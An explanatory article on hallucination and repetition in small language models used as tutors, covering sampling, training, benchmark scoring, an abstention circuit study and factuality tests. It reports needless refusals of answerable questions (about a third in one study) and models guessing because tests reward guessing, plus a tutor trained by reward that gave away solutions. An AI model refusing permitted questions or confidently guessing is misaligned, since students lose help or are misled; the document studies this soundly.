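# Hallucination and repetition in small language models used as tutors

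## Small language models and their use as tutors

A small language model is a text-generating program compact enough to run on a laptop, a phone or a single consumer graphics card. It has up to about 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Schools, universities and independent developers build tutors on such models because they are cheap to run and can work offline. These models sometimes state false things as fact or repeat themselves.

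An invented exchange illustrates both hallucination and repetition. A twelve-year-old asks a tutoring program how to find the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm. The program gives the formula as 2πr, which is the formula for circumference, and calculates an answer of about 18.8. The correct formula, πr², gives about 28.3 square centimetres. When the student writes that the explanation is still unclear, the program repeats the same formula and steps in nearly the same words.

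A student can see that a repeated reply adds nothing, because the first is still on the screen, but nothing there shows that 2πr is the wrong formula for the area of a circle. An adult might remember that area is measured in square units and notice that 2πr gives a length. A child new to the topic can't make that check, and an answer key would not always reveal the error, because 2πr and the correct formula, πr², both give 12.6 for a radius of 2 cm. Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning in Intelligent Tutoring*, use this mix-up as their example of a small error that may leave a lasting misconception. They raise this as a concern but did not measure it, and their tutor ran on GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model, not on a small one.

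The wrong formula is a hallucination, a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material it was given. When a tutor works from a textbook chapter, a claim that appears nowhere in the chapter counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

The second reply is an example of repetition across turns, in which a model reuses the same phrases, questions or explanations in successive replies. A loop occurs within a single reply, when the model produces the same stretch of text over and over, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. Loops are easy to notice, but repetition across turns can be much milder, such as when several replies open with the same praise, and some of it is good teaching. The repetition in the circle example is a problem because the student had just said that the explanation did not work.

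### How a model produces a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary size of 262,000 for Gemma 4, Google's current family of downloadable models. To write a reply, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, a process called next-token prediction.

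The model keeps no memory of the student, so each time it responds, the software normally includes the earlier turns of the conversation in the text so far. In the example, the first explanation was part of the input that produced the second.

Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of token. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

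Suppose a model can choose from only three tokens after the words "The area of a circle is", and that at temperature 1 "π" has a probability of 0.6, "2" has 0.3 and "the" has 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they even out to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The formula does not apply at temperature 0, so the software picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The developers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, recommend a temperature of 1.0 for general tasks and 0.6 for precise coding when their 9-billion-parameter model reasons at length before answering.

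With these made-up numbers, a tutor at temperature 1 would begin its answer with "2" about three times in ten, and "πr" is then a natural continuation. Greedy decoding would avoid this error. But if the model had given "2" a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding would give the wrong formula to every student who asked in those words. A low temperature makes a tutor's answers more consistent, whether or not they are correct.

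### How developers train a model and shrink it

Parameters get their values in training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token throughout a very large body of text. After each prediction, they adjust the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Whatever the model can later state about circles is stored in these parameters, not in a separate table of facts.

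Developers often train small models by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), either by matching its probabilities for the next token or by training on text that it wrote. Google pre-trained the previous generation, Gemma 3, this way, and the 12-billion-parameter version was trained on 12 trillion tokens, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026).

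A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning uses examples of the behaviour they want, such as a few thousand good tutoring dialogues. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one reply better, and makes that reply more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a program that checks a maths answer, or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. The standard for a "better" reply matters a good deal for a tutor, because someone who wants an answer will tend to prefer the reply that gives it, while a tutor often ought to hold it back.

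Quantization leaves the number of parameters alone and stores each one at lower precision. Parameters normally take 16 bits, or two bytes, so a 12-billion-parameter model fills 24 GB of memory. With 4 bits a parameter can take only 16 distinct values, where 16 bits allow 65,536, and the memory falls to roughly a third or a quarter. The Gemma 4 models also take in images, and some of them sound. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives these figures for the memory they need when they handle text only, along with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning:

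| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory after quantization | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB | 60.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 9.0 GB | 2.3 GB | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 24.0 GB | 7.65 GB | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 64.0 GB | 19.2 GB | 85.2 |

The "E" in E2B stands for "effective". The model has about 5 billion parameters, but its effective count of 2.3 billion excludes large lookup tables. This is presumably why Google's documentation lists 11.4 GB of memory to load the E2B at 16 bits, while the technical report lists 4.6 GB.

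Rounding a model's parameters loses information. Developers can limit the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the parameters adjust to it. Google says the resulting models perform almost as well as the originals, but this is its own assessment of general quality and did not test tutoring.

The scores fall steadily as the models get smaller, by 17 points from the 12B to the E2B. But newer small models have caught up with older, larger ones. The E4B slightly outscores Gemma 3 27B, which reached 67.6 with six times as many parameters. Some of that gain probably comes from a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. The extra tokens slow replies on a school laptop, and there can be many of them. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 4B and 9B versions each produced more than 200 million tokens in the firm's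 standard tests.

### What counts as small in late 2026

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. KDnuggets' *Best Small Language Models on Hugging Face Right Now* sets the limit at 7 billion parameters because such models run on a laptop, a consumer graphics card or even a phone. By late 2026, much larger models can run on such hardware. Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a PC with one consumer graphics card. PrismML has compressed a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB by allowing each parameter only two values before scaling, and its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presents the result as the first model of its class to fit on a phone.

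Alibaba's newest open release is also meant for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The "A3B" in its name means that only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for each token. This makes a model faster but no smaller, because the computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory, as Google's documentation explains for a Gemma model of the same design.

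So a limit of 15 billion parameters is a convention. It includes Gemma 4 12B, which Google aims at consumer laptops with at least 16 GB of memory, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*. It also includes the sizes that did best in one of the few comparisons focused on learners. In *There Are No Silly Questions*, Yilmaz and Kostas (2026) tested 14 offline models of 270 million to 32 billion parameters on ten trick scenarios, with learners of Turkish as a heritage language in mind. They judged reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters the best compromise between cost and safety, though ten scenarios are weak evidence for choosing a size. They also found that size alone did not explain how well a model performed.

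Educational projects use a handful of model families. Besides the small Gemma 4 models, these include Qwen3.5 (0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Microsoft's Phi-3 (3.8 billion), Mistral 7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM, which goes down to 135 million. Research tends to lag behind model releases. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (November 2026) cites Phi-3, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 as the small models that have widened the use of AI in education, and all three came out in 2023 or 2024. An error rate for one of these may well overstate the problem in a Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 model of similar size, and the newer model would have to be tested to find out by how much.

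### Why schools and developers choose them

All of these models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. A school that uses a closed model, such as the ones behind the main commercial chatbots, sends each question over the internet to the company that owns the model.

Price is one reason to run a tutor on a local model instead of paying for access to one over a network. *LLMersion* (2026), a framework for low-cost language learning at home, uses local models to avoid the need for paid network access. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) says more cautiously that local models may lower recurring costs. This caution seems right, since a school that lacks spare computers or staff to maintain them has to pay for those first.

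The same benchmark paper's argument about privacy is stronger. If each student uses a model that runs on their own computer, their questions, mistakes and grades can stay on that computer.

Control is a less obvious advantage. A company can update or withdraw a closed model in the middle of a school year, so a tutor that passed its checks in September may behave differently in March, while a downloaded model stays the same. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) gives this as a reason for running JAMN Bot, a university assistant for questions about student policies, on Llama 3.2 3B. The paper also describes the largest open models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, as out of reach for most institutions, so open weights are not enough by themselves.

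Small models can also be used where a cloud service is not an option. In Uganda, where only 9% of rural people use the internet, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Arapai*, built an offline mathematics tutor on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model quantized to under 1.2 GB. At Rice University, Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar (2025), in *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor*, paired SmolLM models with a searchable store of biology textbooks, and they plan versions for phones and the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists phones and the Raspberry Pi among the devices that can run the E2B and E4B models fully offline.

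Small models have these advantages but are less capable, which matters for a task as complex as tutoring. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* notes that they can do worse on complex prompts and may need fine-tuning or a task broken into simpler steps.

### What a tutor has to do besides answer

Software tutors existed before language models. Levonian and colleagues describe the traditional kind, the intelligent tutoring system, as one that sets practice problems and gives hints when a student makes a mistake, with a dedicated component that determines how to respond. A language model has no such component, so any teaching strategy it shows comes from its training and the instructions in its prompt.

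The strategy has to begin with diagnosing the student's mistake. Suppose the student, rather than the tutor, had answered 18.8 for the area of the circle of radius 3. One child gets this answer by confusing area with circumference, and needs to think about what an area measures. Another knows the right formula but reads r² as r times 2, and so calculates π × 3 × 2, which is also 18.8. This child needs to work out 3². Just supplying πr² might help the first child but would not help the second, so a good tutor asks a question first.

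The tutor then gives a hint small enough to leave the student some of the work. If the hint fails, the tutor has to adapt, perhaps with a drawing or by counting squares on a grid. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026), which tests models as programming tutors for middle-school students, gives credit for hinting instead of solving and for building on a student's earlier attempts. The tutor in the opening exchange failed to adapt when it sent the same explanation twice.

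All of this depends on the tutor getting the mathematics right. A tutor that uses 2πr for the area of a circle with radius 3 would mark the correct answer, 28.3, as wrong and start looking for the misconception behind it.

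## Why a small model answers when it does not know

When a tutor model gives 2πr for the area of a circle, it usually has not stored the right formula, or does not recall it reliably, and answers anyway. It could have abstained by saying "I don't know" or that it lacks the information to answer. Adding parameters or giving the model a textbook to consult can supply missing facts, but neither guarantees that it will abstain when a fact is still missing.

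### How many facts a small model holds

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models that had similar training and differ mainly in size. One has 21 billion parameters, somewhat above the 15-billion limit for a small model, and the other has 117 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their results, without internet access, on SimpleQA, which has about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and on PersonQA, which covers facts about people. The last column below shows the remaining questions, to which a model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer.

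| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |

On SimpleQA, the 20B model answered more than nine in ten questions incorrectly and abstained on about one in fifty. The 120B model answered two and a half times as many questions correctly but still abstained on only one in twenty. OpenAI expected the smaller model to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge. On PersonQA, however, the 20B model abstained more often than the 120B model. How readily a model abstains seems to depend a good deal on the questions.

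SimpleQA is also a poor measure of how well a model knows a school syllabus. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 20B model scores 85.3% when it reasons at length, and the 120B model scores 90.0%. Multiple choice is easier because the right answer is listed and a guess is sometimes correct. Even so, the small gap between the two models suggests that a model of the smaller size keeps most of the facts that appear in every textbook and loses rarer ones.

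A model may fail to recognise the subject of a question, or it may recognise the subject but get the details wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in 25 models. They drew subjects at random from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and asked for about 200 words on each, including three particular facts, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of the actor Robin Williams. Their software compared each reply with a description of the subject and recorded a failure to recognise the subject if the two did not match. It then checked the three facts in the replies that passed.

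The five models of 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject in 54.75% of the replies in which they attempted an answer, compared with 11.91% for the larger closed models. The gap in wrong details was smaller, with a rate of roughly 52% for the small models and about 25 points less for the large ones. So the large models mostly described the right subject but got some details wrong, while the small ones often invented a description for a real name. The recognition check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so these rates are approximate, but judging errors probably can't explain a 43-point gap.

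Two of the small models in that study show why missing knowledge and failure to abstain need separate treatment. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that matched the subject on 38.8% of the questions, so they could identify about the same number of subjects. Llama abstained on 31.2% and described the wrong thing on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and described the wrong thing on 58.7%. A student would have seen almost twice as many made-up descriptions from Gemma as from Llama.

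Small models sometimes give wrong answers even when they hold the fact. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters 200 questions about recurring events in 2020 and 2022. Each model answered every question 150 times, and for many questions the same model gave both right and wrong answers. Ricco and colleagues attribute this to unstable recall. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, and they kept only questions that a model had answered correctly several times, so the study can't establish how common the problem is. But it does mean that two students who type the same question may get different answers, one right and one wrong.

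They also found that right answers to a question resembled one another more closely than wrong answers did. A tutor could in principle use this by answering several times in the background and checking whether the answers agree, but this would make its replies much slower on a school laptop.

### Why guessing pays

The habit of answering regardless has roots in pre-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can learn to state falsehoods from text that contains none. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of telling true statements from false ones. Take a mix of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a certain threshold. If this sorts a share *m* of the statements wrongly, then the share of errors in the model's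 own output is at least

2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of plausible statements that are true, and *E* is the number that are false. The last term, δ, measures the overall error in the model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pre-training.

With birthdays, for example, *V*/*E* is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern in the rest of the text helps a model predict a birthday, so *m* is large for those it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds for a model of any size, but it matters more for names, dates and minor events than for a formula like πr², which is in many textbooks and fits with the rest of mathematics.

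Developers could then train the model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no points for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Gemma 4 scores in the previous section. Under such grading, even a random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

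They propose a penalty for wrong answers, and that the instructions state it openly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, turns this into *p* − *t*. So answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*.

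With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula). A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points. With *t* at 0, as in most current tests, there is no penalty and any guess is worth making.

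OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is two percentage points more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Under the same rule, gpt-oss-20b would score about −85, and a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 0, higher than all three models.

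Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives. They did not train one model under each kind of grading and compare the results, so we don't yet know how much of the problem better tests would remove. But the gpt-5-thinking-mini result shows that a developer can cut errors by two thirds while losing very little accuracy.

### How the decision to answer forms inside a model

Training incentives may explain why models guess, but not what happens inside a model when it gets a question it should decline. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all small by the definition used here. The models are two sizes each of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4.

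The study used three sets of questions, each including some that cannot be answered. One set includes unsolved problems and future events. Another pairs questions with a passage that may not contain the answer. The third requires the model to combine several documents, and one that it needs may be missing. A tutor faces a similar situation when its course material covers only part of what a student asks.

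The measurement uses the scores that a model computes for every token before it picks one. Nguyen and colleagues split the vocabulary into 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unclear", and all the others. They then took the highest score in each group and subtracted:

Δ = (highest score among answering tokens) − (highest score among abstaining tokens)

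If Δ, the commit-abstain margin, is zero or above, the model leans towards answering, and if it is below zero, the model leans towards abstaining. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one question that has no answer. By the temperature formula in the previous section, at temperature 1 this makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The margin covers only the first token of a reply, but in 97.6% of cases its sign matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

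In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. So these models contain some signal that a question has no answer. They still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find out where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that a language model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to a running total. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and blocks called MLPs process the information at each position. Because the final scores are computed from the total, the margin is approximately a sum as well:

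Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

Each *v* is one component's contribution, which favours answering if positive and abstaining if negative, and κ combines some fixed terms.

They then gave each candidate component a gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run, training also pushed every gate to close, and in another, it pushed every gate to open. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open in the first run and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed in the second. They call the two groups together the commit-abstain circuit, which made up about 5% of the total components in a typical model.

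The components that promote commitment tend to be in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the margin grew through the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model abstained. The margin then dropped steeply below zero when the model abstained, but when the model answered, the margin kept growing until about 90% of the way through and then fell too little.

When strengthened, the commitment components changed the models' behavior more completely than the abstention components did. At up to three times normal strength, the abstention components cut wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but they also raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment components had the opposite effect, and at ten times normal strength and beyond, it almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions. Even with the abstention components at a thousand times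 normal strength, the models still answered a good share of the unanswerable questions.

The components do not entirely behave as their names suggest. Removing abstention components made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing commitment components, because the models then lost much of their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. An early push to answer followed by a late, weak correction is therefore a fair summary of how the margin moves, but a less reliable description of what each component does.

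Nguyen and colleagues used these findings to train a very small neural network that reads the pushes of 16 to 64 circuit components and decides whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than going by the sign of the margin. Refusals of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two sets of questions not seen in training, the gain fell to 6.9 points.

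Most of this gain came from fewer needless refusals. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so the published figures imply that the share of those the models answered anyway fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% with the tool.

It also needs software that can read a model's internal activity. A school can do this with an open-weight model on its own computer, but not as a customer of a closed model. The study covers only questions that have no answer, so it does not show whether the margin would give a warning when a model gets an answerable question wrong, for example by confusing area with circumference.

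### Whether a larger model is safer

The largest model a school's computers can run would probably contain more facts than a smaller one, but it is much less clear whether it would also be readier to abstain. OpenAI gives a reason to expect the opposite in some cases. A small model with no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

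The pairs in the study by Nguyen and colleagues allow a comparison within each family:

| Family | Sizes | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B → 9B | 34.4% → 10.7% | 26.9% → 45.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B → 12B | 41.1% → 26.3% | 24.8% → 16.0% |
| Llama 3 | 3B → 8B | 31.5% → 20.8% | 38.9% → 45.5% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B → 14B | 23.7% → 35.6% | 29.2% → 9.4% |
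| Phi-4 | 4B → 14B | 32.2% → 16.2% | 21.3% → 36.7% |

In four families, the larger model answered fewer unanswerable questions, but in three of those it also refused more answerable ones. Only Gemma improved on both measures. The 14B version of Ministral answered one and a half times as many unanswerable questions as the 3B version. Its margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the 3B version's did, but it had a stronger bias towards answering. In every family, the larger model made more correct decisions overall, with gains ranging from 0.3 points for Phi-4 to 12 points for Gemma.

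Invented subjects give a cleaner test, because any information a model offers about them must be false. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names to make more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the models abstained in each reply, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

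Model family mattered more than size among the popular small models. Llama 3.1 8B supplied information about invented things in 7.3% of its replies and Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1%, while Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the six models tested in full, did so in 73.3%. The rate also depended on the wording of the question, averaging 16.2% across the six models for questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means. Students ask what a term means far more often than whether it exists, so a student who has misremembered a term will usually ask the riskier kind of question.

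Jung and Gonen also compared sizes within two families. In the Qwen 3 family, error rates generally fell from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. For example, when asked where invented places were or where invented events took place, the 14B model gave an answer 16% of the time and the 32B model 43%. Llama 3 70B did worse than the 8B version on most kinds of question, and made up meanings for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version. These results matter for real subjects too, because across models and question types, how often models declined to answer about invented things correlated strongly with how often they declined to answer about rare real things (0.76), and only weakly with how often they did so about common ones (0.32).

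Programming tutors face a version of this problem when a student asks for a software package that doesn't exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package or feature that sounds real but doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample.

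| Model size | Went along with impossible tasks | Went along with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% |
| 80B and up (5 models) | 32% | 61% |

Size helped a lot with tasks that break a known theorem and much less with invented names. The comparison probably overstates the effect of size, since the four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. The two gpt-oss models, which are the same age, tied at 46% overall. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, went along with 53% of the requests, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

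The difference between theorems and package names is fairly intuitive. A model can learn the principles behind limits in computer science and apply them to a new case. But it cannot tell from a well-formed package name that nobody published it, just as it cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. Misspelled names look odd, and the models handled 86% of them correctly, but they wrote code for 94% of the requests for invented JavaScript packages. The models went along with 43% of requests that began with a remark that the writer was learning the language, compared with 64% of those for a company's internal documentation, which is mildly good news for tutors.

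*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports the widest spread between models. It tested 57 models by asking how much is known about each of 200 invented microbe species, and told them that they could answer "NA". Llama 3.2 3B, the model behind the university assistant JAMN Bot, did worst, failing to answer "NA" for 92% of the names. The best was gpt-5-nano, which failed for 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for the larger gpt-5. A small model can therefore be very good at declining to answer, but gpt-5-nano is a closed model, so a school cannot run it offline.

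These results suggest that parameter count is a weak guide to whether a model will admit ignorance. Model family and training matter more, and the same model can behave very differently between tests. Llama 3.2 3B, which reached 92% on microbes, answered about 32% of the unanswerable questions in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. A school would have to test candidate models on the kinds of questions its students ask, including some with no answer.

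### What abstention costs a tutor

A tutor that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless to students. Needless refusals are already common in small models. The ten models that Nguyen and colleagues tested refused about a third of answerable questions, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 74% of those that required combining several documents. Robertson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, which hardly ever abstains on SimpleQA, declined 56% of their questions. They warn that declining so often severely limits a model's usefulness. Jung and Gonen found that the small models best at declining questions about invented subjects also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones.

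These studies did not measure how needless refusals and invented answers affect students, but a rough calculation can compare the two. If students asked a tutor 100 questions, 90 that it could answer and 10 that it could not, then at the average rates in the commit-abstain study it would refuse about 29 of the 90 and invent answers to 3 of the 10. A tutor that never abstained would invent answers to all 10. The cautious tutor does less harm overall only if an invented answer is at least four times as harmful as a needless refusal. With the add-on network from that study, the tutor would refuse about 11 and invent 2 or 3, so an invented answer would need to be only about one and a half times as harmful for the cautious tutor to do less harm.

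The mix of questions is hypothetical, and the calculation is unfair to the cautious tutor because Nguyen and colleagues counted a refusal as needless whenever the question had an answer, even if the model would have got it wrong. Some of those refusals therefore spared the student an error. Still, most of what students ask has an answer, so a model that looks careful on a test where half the questions are unanswerable may refuse often enough to be tiresome in a classroom.

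A high threshold *t* makes most sense in a tutor for beginners, who are the least able to catch an invented answer. But abstention only helps where the model has some internal signal of uncertainty. A model that has learned a mistake thoroughly will state it confidently at any reasonable threshold.

Wrongful refusals seem avoidable. In the programming study by Dasu and colleagues, the 17 models also received 91 solvable requests that closely resembled the impossible ones, and they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 replies. But they refused too few of the impossible requests. About a fifth of their hallucinated replies warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then supplied the code anyway.

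Training a model to be cautious can also make its answers worse even when it does not refuse to answer. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that write long answers. When the reward strictly required support for every claim, the answers became safer but contained less. Rewarding coverage of the expected content restored the missing substance but also brought back unsupported claims. The best compromise scored support, coverage and relevance together and did not reject an answer for a single failing. A tutor trained under the strict reward might explain photosynthesis in two correct sentences and omit the part the student needed.

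A tutor also has options between answering and refusing. Robertson and colleagues recommend that a model that declines to answer should tell the user where to find reliable information, and a tutor could name the chapter or ask to see the student's working. This extra help carries some risk. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that correctly declined to describe an invented subject, and found that 11 went on to say something false about a related one.

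## Factual errors in tutoring replies, and what a supplied solution changes

A school mathematics tutor rarely gets a question that has no answer, and small models can now solve most of the problems younger students work on. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B solves 92.1% of a standard set of word problems. But a tutor's reply is mostly about the student's attempt, so a model that can solve a problem may still misquote it, misread the attempt or give bad advice.

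Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, measured how often tutoring replies contain factual errors. They had several models write the tutor's next reply at 1,000 points in maths tutoring dialogues, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply was factual. Half of the dialogues come from longer tutoring conversations. In the other half, the tutor sets a problem and the student answers with a complete solution. Language models wrote the student's side in all of the dialogues. The published percentages imply that the student was wrong in 479 of the 1,000 cases.

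### What counts as a factual reply

A reply counts as factual only if every number, calculation and detail in it fits the problem and what the student has written so far. Petukhova and colleagues told GPT-5 to judge this strictly, so one error fails the whole reply. GPT-5 also put each failed reply into one of four categories: an invented detail of the problem, an invented detail of the student's work, incorrect feedback or mathematics, and anything else, such as a made-up name for the student. In one problem, two of Max's eight children have five children each. A reply from the tutoring model TutorRL-7B gave the number as three, which is an invented detail of the problem.

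The table shows the percentage of factual replies from each model before Petukhova and colleagues did any training of their own.

| Model | All replies | Student wrong | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| SocraticLM (6B) | 50.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% |
| TutorRL-7B | 39.8% | 33.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38.1% | 15.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 2.1% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.7% | 3.1% | 19.6% |

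When the student was wrong, only 10 of Qwen3-8B's 479 replies passed. SocraticLM did best among the small models, but largely because its replies contain few claims that could be false.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the tutor *SocraticLM* by fine-tuning ChatGLM3-6B on 35,000 dialogues about primary-school problems. GPT-4 played the teacher, the student and a supervisor who revised the teacher's turns. To keep the teaching consistent, the researchers first split each problem into guiding questions, and the teacher opened each dialogue with the first of these. SocraticLM seems to have learned to open this way even when the student is already past that step. When a student calculated that Max has 52 grandchildren instead of 58, it asked how many children Max has, although the problem gives that number and the student had already used it.

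A question like this can't be wrong, but it doesn't help the student find the mistake either. GPT-5 classified only 4.6% of SocraticLM's factual replies to wrong solutions, or about 11 replies, as clearly signalling a mistake. The figure for GPT-5's own replies, which it also classified, was 94%.

TutorRL-7B has a different weakness. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained it from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. The tutor talks to a simulated student, played by Llama 3.1 8B, about a problem that this student often gets wrong. The student then tries the problem several times, and the tutor earns

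reward = *s* − λ × *r*

Here *s* is the share of the student's final answers that are correct, and *r* is 1 if a model judge rejects the conversation because the tutor gave away the solution or was unhelpful, and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the size of the penalty, λ. With no penalty, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points but gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With λ at 1.5, the tutor raised the success rate by 21.2 points and gave away the solution in 5.4% of conversations.

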